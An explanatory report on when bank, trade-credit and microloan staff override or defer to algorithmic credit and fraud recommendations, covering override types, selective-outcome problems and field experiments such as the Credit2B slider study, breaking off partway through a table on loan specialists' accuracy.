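# How bank staff overrule or defer to algorithmic credit and fraud recommendations

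## How banks divide credit and fraud decisions between models and staff

Banks and other lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to default on a loan and how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. In some cases the model's output determines the decision automatically. In others, a loan officer, an underwriter (the employee who judges whether an application meets the lender's standards) or a fraud investigator treats the output as a recommendation and makes the decision. A staff decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override. The quality of overrides affects both the bank's finances and how many customers are unfairly refused. Regulators and lawmakers often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect, to catch the model's mistakes.

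In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms reported that they already used AI. According to Financial Institutions News, around 55% of the uses had some degree of automated decision-making, with 24% semi-autonomous, meaning they were designed to include some human oversight.

Those figures cover the whole financial sector. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) looks more closely at credit and fraud, drawing on its supervisors' meetings with 13 banks. The banks said that people make most credit decisions with a model's support, while small retail loans often go through automatically. They disagreed about what "human in the loop" means, and at some banks it meant only explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked. These are the banks' own accounts, and Singh,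 Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI's impact on banking* against generalising from so small a sample.

### From a loan application to a decision

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies to an American bank for a credit card. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, sets out the next steps in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024). The text dates from March 2007, so it is a better guide to the steps and the vocabulary than to how much banks automate today.

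The bank first obtains the electrician's file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records. A scoring model then awards points for facts such as current debts, past missed payments and time in the present job, and adds them up. The bank compares the total with a cut-off score. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the same manual, explains that management picks the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more applicants against the extra defaults. Some banks automatically approve applications above one score, decline those below another, and send those in between, known as the review band, to a person. Others use two scores, one from the application form and one from the bureau, and look more closely at anyone who passes one and fails the other. Banks can also apply separate rules, such as counting a bankruptcy on file against an applicant whatever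 the score.

The electrician's score falls just short of the cut-off, so the file goes to an underwriter. The underwriter has the application, the credit report and the bank's written guidelines, and can ask for more, such as proof of income from self-employment. If the underwriter approves the card, the decision is a low-side override, because the model would have refused the applicant. Refusing an applicant whom the model would approve is a high-side override. An override requires a recommendation to depart from, so where a bank's system gives middling cases a score but no verdict, one can count overrides only by treating the cut-off as the verdict.

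The FDIC classifies overrides by the reason for them. An informational override rests on a fact that the scoring process did not include. An intuitional override substitutes staff judgment for the model and requires no new fact. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for a type of application, so it may involve no personal judgment. A high override rate alone therefore does not show whether a bank's underwriters notice facts the model lacks, stubbornly prefer their own judgment, or follow many special rules.

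Underwriters often add soft information, which models handle badly. Soft information is hard to record as data, such as what a loan officer learns in an interview. Hard information is what a lender can record in standard form, such as income, debts and repayment history. The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) points out that a loan officer who reads a business plan and gives it a mark out of ten has turned soft information into hard.

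How much soft information the decision-maker has depends heavily on the bank's size. In that survey of US banks' practices in 2022, decision-makers met the applicant at some stage at 95% of banks with under $500 million in assets, but at only 24% of banks with over $50 billion. Large banks were more likely to automate decisions, with 46% using a scoring model to approve or deny business loans automatically, compared with 9% of small banks. The share of large banks that would automatically approve a loan fell from 28% for a $25,000 loan to 11% for a $250,000 loan and 1% for a loan of $1 million or more. So the staff with the most to add to a model's score tend to work where there is no automatic decision to override. At a large bank, a person reviewing a small loan may have much the same hard information as the model.

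According to NatWest's guide for business customers, *How we make a decision*, the British bank lets them appeal a refusal to an independent team, which checks that the original decision took the right information into account.

### From a flagged payment to a decision

Now suppose the electrician's account sends $4,000 to a new recipient. A fraud model scores the payment while it is in progress. Banks can let payments with low scores through, block those with high scores and send those in between to investigators. At the banks in the ECB workshops, models produced alerts in real time and fraud specialists followed them up. All of these banks involved staff, though some did so only afterwards, for instance when a customer complained.

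Fraud investigators use different information from underwriters. They have the alert, the account's history and, often most useful, the customer, who can say whether the payment was intended, though a customer deceived by a swindler may say yes in good faith. Investigators also have less time. Three-quarters of the banks in the FDIC survey took up to two weeks over a typical small-business loan, and a payment can seldom wait that long.

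Credit and fraud decisions can each go wrong in two ways. In a wrong approval, the bank makes a loan that later defaults or lets through a fraudulent payment. In a wrong refusal, it turns down a borrower who would have repaid or blocks a legitimate payment. These terms describe outcomes, so even a sensible decision can be a wrong approval. If a bank lends to borrowers who each have a 3% chance of default, about three in a hundred will default.

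Staff show automation bias when they follow a model's recommendation even though the available evidence should have led them to reject it. They show algorithm aversion when they reject a model's recommendation even though following it would do better on average. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, published in the journal *Management Science*, attributes aversion partly to users' belief that the algorithm ignores relevant costs or information. In lending, that belief is sometimes correct, so refusing to follow the model is not in itself a sign of bias.

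The same overview describes demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew anything the algorithm did not, so they relied on it too much in some cases and too little in others. An underwriter with this habit would give the model too much weight after spotting a forged payslip, and too little when the file contained nothing the model lacked.

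### Why good overrides are hard to recognise

To judge an override, a bank would have to know what would have happened under the other decision, and for loans it usually cannot find out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that banks do not observe repayment by people to whom they deny loans, so tests of a model on past data cover only approved applicants. This problem, known as selective outcomes, affects the two kinds of override differently.

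| Model's recommendation | Staff decision | Does the bank see whether the borrower repays? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse (high-side override) | No |
| Refuse | Approve (low-side override) | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

A bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes. It can therefore tell when a low-side override, in which staff approve an applicant the model would refuse, goes bad. It cannot tell whether an applicant would have repaid if staff refused them in a high-side override, against the model's recommendation, or if staff and the model both refused them. Even if every low-side override were repaid, that record would not show how many other good applicants staff had missed.

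*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a lender can misjudge its own model by testing it only on applicants it previously accepted. In a simulation, such a test suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model would approve would go bad, while a sample representing all applicants put the figure at about 21%. The error was much smaller with real data from Monedo, a consumer lender, where tests that ignored refused applicants missed the true bad-loan rate by about 3.6 percentage points. The researchers could check this only because the data included loans that Monedo had approved at random, and they knew of just one other group of studies with similar data.

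Such samples are rare because, in the FDIC's view, it costs too much to lend to people who are expected to default just to learn from them. Lenders commonly use "reject inference" instead, which means making assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed. For high-side overrides, where lenders refuse applicants who passed the model's cut-off, FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, from the company behind the best-known American credit score, advises lenders with many such refusals to consider approving a small portion and tracking the results. This should cost far less than lending to people with low scores, because these applicants passed the cut-off.

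Selective outcomes are harder to handle when staff act on information outside the recorded facts, as they do in an informational override. If staff used only the recorded facts, an analyst could compare a refused applicant with an approved one who had the same income, debts and history. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a manual refusal because of a County Court Judgment, an English court order over an unpaid debt, that the scoring model did not include. The refused applicant looks the same on paper as others who got loans, but is probably a worse risk. An analyst who assumes that the two would have repaid equally often will conclude that the underwriter turned away good business. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* treats this as the harder half of the problem. In such cases, the 2026 paper offers a range of possible answers, and it obtains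 a single figure only by assuming that the recorded facts account for who was selected.

Estimates of how well a risk score works can vary widely when some outcomes are missing. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) studied 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third ended in a loan, and the researchers could see defaults only for those. Some applicants might have turned down an offer for reasons missing from the data, such as a better offer from a competitor. The researchers therefore tested how their conclusions would change if applicants without a loan were riskier than borrowers with the same recorded features. They measured how well a risk score ranks people on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the two groups were equally risky, the score's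 result was 0.637. If applicants without a loan could be up to one and a half times as likely to default, the result could be anywhere from 0.575, which is not far above guessing, to 0.705.

Overrides also make it harder for a bank to judge the model. If underwriters reject the worst applicants the model would approve, the remaining loans perform well and the model looks better than it is. The FDIC warns that heavy overriding amounts to having no cut-off and jeopardises management's ability to measure the scoring system.

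Randomly assigning applications to underwriters can help when an experiment is too expensive. If one underwriter approves more applications than another, the lenient underwriter's additional loans provide some information about applicants the strict one would have refused. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such differences to set limits on the unknown default rate. The method requires truly random assignment. A bank can most easily report the average default rate for override loans, but that figure is no substitute for this method.

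### When a right to override pays

Measurement aside, simple arithmetic shows what staff would have to achieve. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the model's recommendation is wrong. Staff reverse a share *s* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the correct ones. Reversing a wrong recommendation gains *G*; reversing a correct one costs *C*. Staff then mend *e·s* of all cases and spoil (1 − *e*)·*f* of them, so the net gain per case is

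*e·s·G* − (1 − *e*)·*f·C*

The right to override pays when this is above zero, which one can rewrite as

*s/f* > [(1 − *e*)/*e*] × [*C/G*]

The left side is the skill of the staff, measured by how much more likely they are to reverse a wrong recommendation than a correct one. The right side is the odds that the model is correct, multiplied by the relative cost of reversing a correct decision. Automation bias lowers *s*, the chance that staff reverse a wrong recommendation, and algorithm aversion raises *f*, the chance that they reverse a correct one.

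In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, staff reverse 40% of the model's errors and 5% of its correct outputs. The benefit of correcting an error equals the harm of reversing a correct output.

| Model's error share | Wrong recommendations | Decisions mended | Decisions spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 50 | about −46 |

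In every row, staff are eight times as likely to reverse an error as a correct output. Their reversals fix more errors than they introduce as long as the model errs in more than one case in nine, or about 11%. Below that rate, correct outputs are so common that reversing even 5% of them introduces more errors than staff fix. If the model erred in 1% of cases and staff still caught 40% of its errors, they could reverse only about one correct output in 250 without adding errors overall.

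Reviewers can remain useful as a model improves, because their value depends on the error share among the cases they see, and a bank can choose those cases. A model that errs in 1% of all cases may err in 20% of those in the review band, where the first row of the table applies. *s* and *f* may also change as the model improves. Staff who have watched it succeed for a year may override it less often, which spoils fewer correct decisions but may also let more errors through.

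The table also assumes equal costs, but in lending they are far from equal. Kozodoi and colleagues assume that accepting a bad applicant costs more than rejecting a good one. If a lender earns $1,000 on a sound loan and loses $5,000 on a default, it breaks even on applicants with a one-in-six chance of default, because five gains of $1,000 balance one loss of $5,000. It should put its cut-off there. The model recommends refusing an applicant slightly riskier than the cut-off, yet about five in six such people would have repaid, so *e* is about 5/6. *G* is $1,000 and *C* is $5,000, so the right-hand side of the condition comes to about 1, and staff need only be somewhat more likely to reverse a wrong refusal than a correct one. For an applicant with a 1% chance of default, whom the model would approve, *e* is 1%, *G* is $5,000 and *C* is $1,000, so staff must be about 20 times as likely to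 reverse an error as a correct output. This is the best argument for a review band around the cut-off, since a little extra knowledge is enough there, while hardly any reviewer knows enough to improve on the model's recommendations far from it.

The formula also omits the time review takes. In the first row of the table, review produces a net gain of 40 correct decisions per 1,000 cases. If each corrected decision is worth $1,000, review is worthwhile only if it costs less than $40 a case, before counting the customer's wait.

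The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says that overrides can widen access to credit, but that their nature and use could result in unlawful discrimination. The 2025 paper *Unequal Uncertainty* considers both possibilities for a lender whose system flags uncertain predictions. A loan officer who approves a flagged applicant may have information that the model lacks, particularly about groups with little data. But officers may also refuse flagged applicants whom the model rated as low risks. If those refusals fall more often on a protected group, human review leaves that group worse off than the model alone would have, so an override policy could be profitable and still be unlawful.

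Customers may value a human decision for its own sake. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) on AI-based investment advice, a business related to lending. Involving a human adviser made customers trust the advice more and take it up more often, and the researchers did not attribute this to customers believing the advice was better. A bank might therefore keep a human reviewer even where overrides bring no net gain, and for some decisions the law requires one.

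## Trade-credit lenders who could adjust the model's credit line

A lender's ordinary records seldom show whether its staff can tell a model's errors from its correct outputs, but an experiment can, by giving some lenders more room to override the model than others. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta ran such an experiment with 428 trade creditors, firms that deliver goods to business customers and let them pay later. Trade creditors face the same danger of default as banks, but they also earn a profit on the goods, and they often know more about a customer because they take its orders and may visit its premises. In both the draft and the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), the overall result was that lenders with more room to override saw larger falls in credit risk and larger rises in sales orders.

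### From a score to a credit line

All 428 lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that scores business customers. Every month they uploaded what each customer owed them and how overdue it was. Credit2B combined these records with credit bureau reports, financial statements, bankruptcy notices and other data. It trained a neural network on the combined data to predict whether customers would pay on time or late, and converted the output into a score from 0 to 100.

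The platform then turned the score into a recommended credit line, the most a supplier should let a customer owe. It started with the amount that would suit a customer with a perfect score, given how much the two firms traded, and reduced it for riskier customers. The average line was about $92,000.

Trade loans of this kind carry no interest, so the supplier decides only how much to lend. It overrides the model by letting the customer owe more or less than the recommended line. Lenders see repayment only on the credit they grant, but this is less of a problem here than in a bank's yes-or-no decisions. A supplier that halves a customer's line still finds out whether the customer repays what it borrows, though it learns nothing about repayment if it refuses credit outright.

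Before the experiment, employers decided how far staff could depart from the recommendation. Some firms required strict adherence, some allowed small departures, and some wanted a senior manager to approve any departure. On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider with a marker set at the model's recommendation. Staff could drag the marker left, towards "Conservative", or right, towards "Aggressive", and were instructed to do so if they had private information about the customer. Moving the marker also changed the credit report that many firms need on file before they approve a loan, so an override no longer conflicted with the report. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew it was in an experiment.

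The researchers used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change among lenders without the slider from the change among lenders with it over the same months. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as seasonal trade. The data covered close to 500,000 customers from October 2018 to February 2019. Because many customers bought from several suppliers, the researchers could also compare how lenders with and without the slider treated the same customer in the same month.

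### What lenders did with the slider

Before the slider was introduced, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended line by about 51% on average in both groups of lenders. Afterwards, the gap grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider, which Costello and colleagues describe as an 18% larger increase. On a $100,000 line, an extra 18 points would widen the average gap from about $51,000 to about $69,000. In the stricter comparison, of the same customer in the same month, the extra increase was 13 points. The platform did not record how lenders moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts customers owed.

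Before lenders had the slider, over half of their lending went to customers in the top fifth of the score range. With it, they shifted some of this credit to customers with lower scores, without detectably changing their total lending. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. This imbalance may be partly because a lender cannot cut a loan by more than 100% but can raise it by any amount. Still, staff seem to have used the slider mainly to back customers they thought the model underrated.

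### Where the adjustments reduced late payment

To see whether staff had chosen well, the researchers held each customer's share of a lender's portfolio at its December 2018 level and measured how much of the lending became overdue through January and February. They also tracked the customers' scores from Experian, a credit bureau that does not use Credit2B's lending data in its scoring. Each figure below is the change among lenders with the slider minus the change among the other lenders.

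| Customers | Share of lending newly overdue | Experian score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.130 | +2.8 |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −0.178 | +3.9 |
| Private firms with social media accounts | −0.045 (no clear effect) | +1.0 (no clear effect) |
| Firms with publicly traded shares | −0.013 (no clear effect) | +0.4 (no clear effect) |
| Customers with many suppliers | +0.249 (weak evidence) | −0.8 (no clear effect) |

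Costello and colleagues describe the overall figure as a 13% larger reduction in late payment. The gain came from private firms that neither published accounts nor used Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. These firms made up only about 11% of monthly observations of private customers. Extra discretion brought no reliable improvement for the others.

The researchers' explanation is private information, meaning facts that a supplier has and the model's data do not include. Among loans with large departures from the model, 18% involved a customer whom staff had written a comment about in the previous year, compared with 6% of loans with small departures. In one such file, a customer's employee promised that the firm would eventually pay, because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. In the same message, the employee admitted that the firm often asked them to wait a week before cashing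 a paycheck. A score built on payment records would reflect the shortage of cash but probably not the goodwill. Lenders with the slider also disagreed widely about the same customer. If they had all been correcting for a public fact that the model had missed, they should have moved its credit line in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts this explanation. Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model, and before the experiment most credit lines already differed materially from the recommendation. The slider may therefore have reminded staff of a freedom they already had. Sutherland adds that the extra departures were almost three times as large for newer customers as for long-standing ones, although a supplier should learn more about a customer over time. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate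 new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. This reply is plausible but rests on conversations with lenders. Sutherland also notes that departures looked larger for publicly traded customers, but this evidence is weaker because the estimate comes from only 1,661 observations and could be due to chance.

The two accounts agree that the prompt changed what staff did and that fewer customers then paid late. If Sutherland is right, a lender could get some of the benefit by asking staff at the right moment what they know, without giving them new authority.

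It is harder to say why the benefit did not extend to firms with social media accounts. The researchers conclude that models like this one had begun to use social media, which left staff with less to add. But firms with a Facebook page probably differ from firms without one in size or other ways, and the study does not list the model's inputs. Costello, who sat on Credit2B's advisory board, knew the inputs but had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

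There are other reasons for caution. Two months is a short time in which to judge credit decisions. The researchers chose the customer groups after the experiment had begun and had not registered a plan in advance, which raises the risk that some differences arose by chance. An automated search for the customers on whom the slider had the most effect found similar groups, but it measured the effect by how far lenders departed from the model, not by whether customers paid. Both groups of lenders used the model and could override it, so the results show the value of somewhat more discretion, not how the best-informed lender would compare with the best model.

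### Overriding the model to win a customer

Staff may also override a credit model for reasons unrelated to credit risk. A supplier that refuses to raise a customer's credit line may lose the order to a rival. Costello and colleagues looked for signs of this pressure among customers with more suppliers than the median customer. In this group, lenders with the slider raised credit lines more often than they cut them, and more of their lending then became overdue.

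The evidence for that second result is mixed. The rise in overdue lending is large but imprecise, and it is hard to reconcile with the overall result. Lending showed no clear change for customers with few suppliers and got worse for customers with many, yet it improved overall. The overall change should normally lie between the changes for the two groups. Credit2B's score for contested customers fell by 1.2 points more at lenders with the slider, but that score may respond to changes in lending, and the fall in Experian's score could be due to chance. The strongest evidence is that loans to these customers became about 0.2 percentage points more likely to go to a collection agency.

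Sales orders, by contrast, grew by 68% more at lenders with the slider, according to the researchers, but their estimate of 0.679 is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 97%. A near doubling within two months, with no detectable rise in total lending, is hard to take at face value. The margin of error runs from about 4% to over 250%. The data also include only each lender's total orders, so it is impossible to tell whether the new orders came from the contested customers.

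Even so, the behaviour would make commercial sense. Suppose a supplier charges $100,000 for goods that cost it $70,000. It gains $30,000 if the customer pays and loses $70,000 if the customer never pays, so it breaks even at a 30% chance of non-payment. A bank that lends the same customer $100,000 to earn $5,000 breaks even at just under 5%. Credit2B had trained its network only to separate late payment from timely payment, without accounting for the profit on a sale. Staff who cared about that profit would rationally lend some customers more than the model recommended and accept more late payment as a result.

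Someone who judged these overrides by late payment alone would count them as mistakes. Banks can make the same error when they review a loan officer's decision to approve a thin-margin loan to keep a company's deposits and payroll business. They can just as easily excuse bad loans, because "we needed the customer" can justify almost any of them. Costello and colleagues could not observe how lenders rewarded their staff, and a manager with a sales target might lend more to contested customers whether or not the firm gained. To tell which overrides helped the firm, a lender would have to record the commercial reason at the time and later check whether the expected business arrived. It could also train the model on profit, which would remove some of the need to override.

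### Recorded facts and phone calls at a Chinese lender

The slider experiment shows the combined effect of everything staff brought to the decision, good and bad. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, tried to separate these effects, using 33,879 loans that a Chinese company made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The company charged every borrower 24% to 25% interest a year, so its loan officers mainly decided how much to lend. No algorithm advised them, but the study shows what officers could add to a model and where they would do better not to adjust it.

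The separation was possible because the company assigned applications to officers at random and stored all the hard information they saw, such as age, credit history and cash flow. Random assignment meant that no officer had an easier set of borrowers than another. Officers got soft information from photographs of the business and phone calls to the borrower, relatives or colleagues.

Liu trained a model for each of 28 officers to predict how much that officer would lend based on hard information alone. Liu treated any difference between the actual and predicted amounts as the effect of soft information. The difference also includes noise, such as the officer's mood, but it was not only noise, because it predicted which loans would be profitable.

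Liu trained another model to predict repayment from the same hard information. To compare it fairly with the officers, Liu reassigned the loan sizes they had granted each month, giving the largest loans to the borrowers the model rated safest. The table gives the profit, as a share of the amount lent, on 6,776 loans that Liu kept out of the training data.

| Who or what set the loan size | Profit rate |
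|---|---|
| Simple linear model, hard information | 13.5% |
| Officers, hard information only | 14.0% |
| Officers, hard and soft information | 15.6% |
| Machine-learning model, hard information | 21.5% |

Only the 15.6% is profit the company actually made. Liu calculated the other figures, using differences between generous and cautious officers to estimate how loan size affects repayment. Officers had approved all the loans studied, so the results concern how much to lend and provide little evidence about whom to refuse.

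Liu estimates that soft information added 1.6 percentage points to profit, which is a minimum because the method misses some of its value. The model beat officers who used only hard information by 7.5 points. The soft information officers gathered in conversations therefore offset about a fifth of what they lost by misreading the hard information. A simple linear model did worse than the officers. The stronger model used 147 facts about a borrower and took account of how they combined, while officers relied on 25 to 56 and mostly added them up.

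Officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28% had at least one such figure, against 16% of those who repaid. But officers marked down borrowers with such figures further than the model did, and the more experienced officers were, if anything, more prone to this. The figures also led officers to spend longer on these applications, 77 minutes against 68, and made their soft information slightly better at predicting repayment. In the published version, Liu (2022) calls the figures "red flags" that show officers where to ask questions.

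Liu's results help explain why the slider could help even though people handle hard information badly. Staff were told to use it to add private information, not to give a second opinion on the score. In the FDIC's terms, this encouraged informational overrides and discouraged intuitional ones. An underwriter who calls about a fall in cash flow and learns that a large customer paid late has a reason to depart from the model, but one who merely finds the fall worrying is probably giving too much weight to something the model has already counted. Neither study compared the two kinds of override, but together they make a good case for requiring staff to name the new fact behind an override.

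### How much of the human advantage remains

Both studies describe old technology. The slider experiment ran in the winter of 2018–19 and used a neural network that Credit2B had introduced in 2017. Liu's loans are older still. Wang (2014), then a doctoral candidate in economics, described lending as an area where people still beat machines, but Liu's loans, from about the same years, suggest that machines were already better at using hard information.

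People kept their advantage in soft information because, according to Liu, it was difficult to train a computer to match an officer's adaptability in conversation. That reason no longer applies, since language models can now hold such conversations. They can also turn e-mails, photographs and officers' notes into data for a scoring model. Even without language models, Liu captured some of the officers' skill by training a model on the loans of those who were best at gathering soft information. This model did better than either the officers or the original model, because it gave more weight to recorded facts that tended to accompany useful soft information.

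The human advantage in interpreting soft information has therefore probably shrunk a good deal since these studies, but the advantage in having access to it may last longer. A rumour that a customer has lost its largest buyer cannot affect a score until someone records it, and the employee who admitted to waiting for a paycheck was writing to a supplier that had treated the firm well. Borrowers may be more or less frank with an automated caller, but neither study shows which. Soft information still seems to matter where officers work with a newer model. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that officers at a Chinese small-business lender added more profit to an AI system's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information.

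## Microloan evaluators, model explanations and training

Staff who know only the recorded facts about a borrower can still improve on a model if they notice errors in how it uses those facts. A lender can help by showing them the model's rationale, the factors that counted most towards its recommendation, and by training them to judge when the model is likely to be wrong. Two papers on rationales come from microlending, the business of making very small loans, which is closely related to banking.

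### When a rationale helped

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had loan evaluators work with an algorithm under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. In every condition they first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. This let the researchers compare the evaluator's initial decision, the algorithm's recommendation and the final decision. They counted both correct approvals and correct refusals. Counting correct refusals requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the applicants presumably all received loans whatever the evaluators decided.

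The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that, in all four conditions, evaluators working with the algorithm did better than evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that the rationale increased this gain when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had limited information.

One plausible reason is that evaluators with few facts cannot check a rationale, so the rationale only makes the recommendation more persuasive. If the algorithm recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan because of a recent fall in income, an evaluator with three years of monthly figures may notice that the shop's income falls every winter, while one with only the latest figure has no way to test the algorithm's reason.

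### A few well-aimed overrides

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that following the algorithm was usually sensible because it was already highly accurate. Lu attributes the improvement to evaluators correcting the algorithm's errors in a "relatively small set of cases", but does not say how many. Showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective, but not much more common.

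Evaluators chose best when they responded to what Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, where the factors behind a recommendation seem inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusal and list among its main factors both a string of missed payments and a perfect record on a larger loan. The researchers found that such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm, especially when it was wrong.

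Evaluators also departed from the algorithm more often when they reached decisions differently from it, but those differences did not improve the final decisions. This counts against the common argument that human reviewers add value simply by thinking differently from a machine, because thinking differently leads staff to reverse correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

Disagreement also had a nonlinear effect on the quality of decisions, and Lu says that too much of it made decisions worse. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose an algorithm is wrong on 100 of 1,000 applications. Its reasons conflict on 40 applications, and it is wrong on 16 of those. An evaluator looks at the 40 again and overrides the algorithm on 14, then overrides it on another 50 applications based on little more than a hunch.

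| Overrides | Errors mended | Correct decisions spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 40 with conflicting reasons | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 50 of the other 960 | about 4 | about 46 | about −42 |

Even among the 40, overriding every recommendation would have corrected 16 decisions and made 24 others wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, an algorithm that weighs its inputs well is right at least half the time when its reasons conflict. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to review a file again, but is not enough on its own to reverse the decision.

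The researchers controlled how much evaluators saw, so they can have some confidence in their findings about the rationale's effect. But they did not control which recommendations evaluators rejected or which rationales contained contradictions. Applications with contradictory rationales may differ in other ways that make errors easier to spot, so it is uncertain whether the contradictions themselves helped.

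Arizona State University introduced the interview by saying that loan officers made better decisions when they were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations. That claim goes beyond the experiment, which varied information and disclosure but had no condition in which anyone urged evaluators to be sceptical. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a bank tells its underwriters to challenge the model more often. The bank would do worse if the extra challenges resembled the 50 hunches in the table.

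Lu adds that collaboration reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing wrong approvals, and without loosening approval standards overall. This benefits applicants, but it is less certain that the lender gains. If a default costs five times what a sound loan earns, one extra default cancels the profit from five sound loans that would otherwise have been refused, and a rise that small could easily be statistically insignificant.

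### Rich information and explanations together

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied the amount of information, whether a person worked with the machine, and whether its output came with an explanation, and they mainly measured the default rate. Evaluators reduced defaults significantly compared with the machine alone when they had both a large volume of information and an explanation, but not when they had only one of the two.

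Lu and Zhang also found that predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the evaluators got better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. The lower default rate would be weak evidence of this by itself, because a lender can cut its default rate just by refusing more people.

The researchers draw on dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive judgment from slower, deliberate reasoning. They argue that an explanation prompts the evaluator to reconsider the case, and that a full file provides the information needed to do so. Evaluators connected a factor they had just noticed with others they had overlooked. For instance, an explanation might cite a recent change of address as a warning sign. An evaluator who then notices a new, better-paid job elsewhere in the file may conclude that the applicant moved for work.

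Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and using people for what they call "random" cases, in which the applicant's features form no consistent pattern. This conflicts with the usual practice of sending middling scores to a reviewer. Reviewers need less skill to be useful on middling scores than on any others, but they may lack even that much. An applicant can get a middling score because every fact in the file is middling, which leaves a reviewer little to work with, or because strong evidence for and against the applicant cancels out. Review is likely to help only in the second case. A bank could therefore choose cases for review partly by how far the evidence conflicts, although neither paper tested such a rule.

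### Whether the two papers share an experiment

Lu and Zhang worked on both papers, the same Chinese research grant supported both, and both experiments varied the amount of information and the presence of an explanation. Wang and colleagues describe four conditions in which evaluators always worked with the algorithm, while Lu and Zhang describe two stages and also varied whether evaluators worked with the algorithm at all. Lu's research page lists the papers separately, with no indication of whether they draw on the same evaluators or loans.

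It is therefore safer not to treat the two papers as independent confirmations. They also partly disagree, since Wang and colleagues found that people added value in all four conditions, whereas Lu and Zhang found a benefit only when rich information and an explanation came together. This may be because the papers measure different outcomes. Approving a creditworthy applicant whom the model would have rejected makes decisions more accurate but may barely change the default rate. Both papers agree that an explanation works best when staff have enough information to check it, which is the most important point for a bank.

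### Gender and other biases

The same combination of rich information and explanations narrowed gender gaps in Lu and Zhang's experiment. A smaller gap need not mean more loans for women. *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of microloan decisions by Lu, Hu, Huang and Li, found that evaluators favoured women, according to Lu's research page. The bias came partly from a preference for lending to women and partly from beliefs about how risky female applicants were. In simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and more profitable. Algorithms trained on the evaluators' past decisions were less biased than the evaluators, even when designed with no attempt at fairness.

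Lenders may also reduce bias by giving staff a weaker role. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) examines a Chinese company that lends against borrowers' cars. The company first gave loan officers a credit score as advice, then let an algorithm decide unless an officer chose to override it. Under the second system, the gap between local and non-local borrowers in loan size relative to car value shrank substantially, and the difference in their default rates did not worsen. Officers made only modest adjustments. The lender changed systems over time instead of assigning them at random, so other changes at the company could have contributed. The system is still a useful alternative to the microloan approach, which keeps the evaluator's full authority and tries to improve the evaluator's thinking.

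### Loan specialists who saw a score

There is little evidence on training lending staff. The most detailed experiment with professionals, Dreyfuss and Hoong's *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025), mainly tested different ways of displaying a score, but it gave every participant some of the instruction and feedback that a training course might include. The 149 participants, recruited in October and November 2024, were American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors. They had 12 years' experience on average, though only about a third had worked at a bank or credit union.

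Each specialist judged 60 simplified applications taken from the records of Home Credit, a multinational lender. The records showed whether each borrower had repaid on time. The specialists saw facts such as income, age, time in the present job and three credit scores. The AI model had all of these facts and more, and the specialists knew it had everything they could see. The decisions were hypothetical, and the specialists earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct one.

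Specialists first completed ten practice cases without AI and were told how well they had done. They were also told what share of applicants repay, what data the model was trained on, how to read its score and how often it was right. They then judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
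| The model's estimated chance of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
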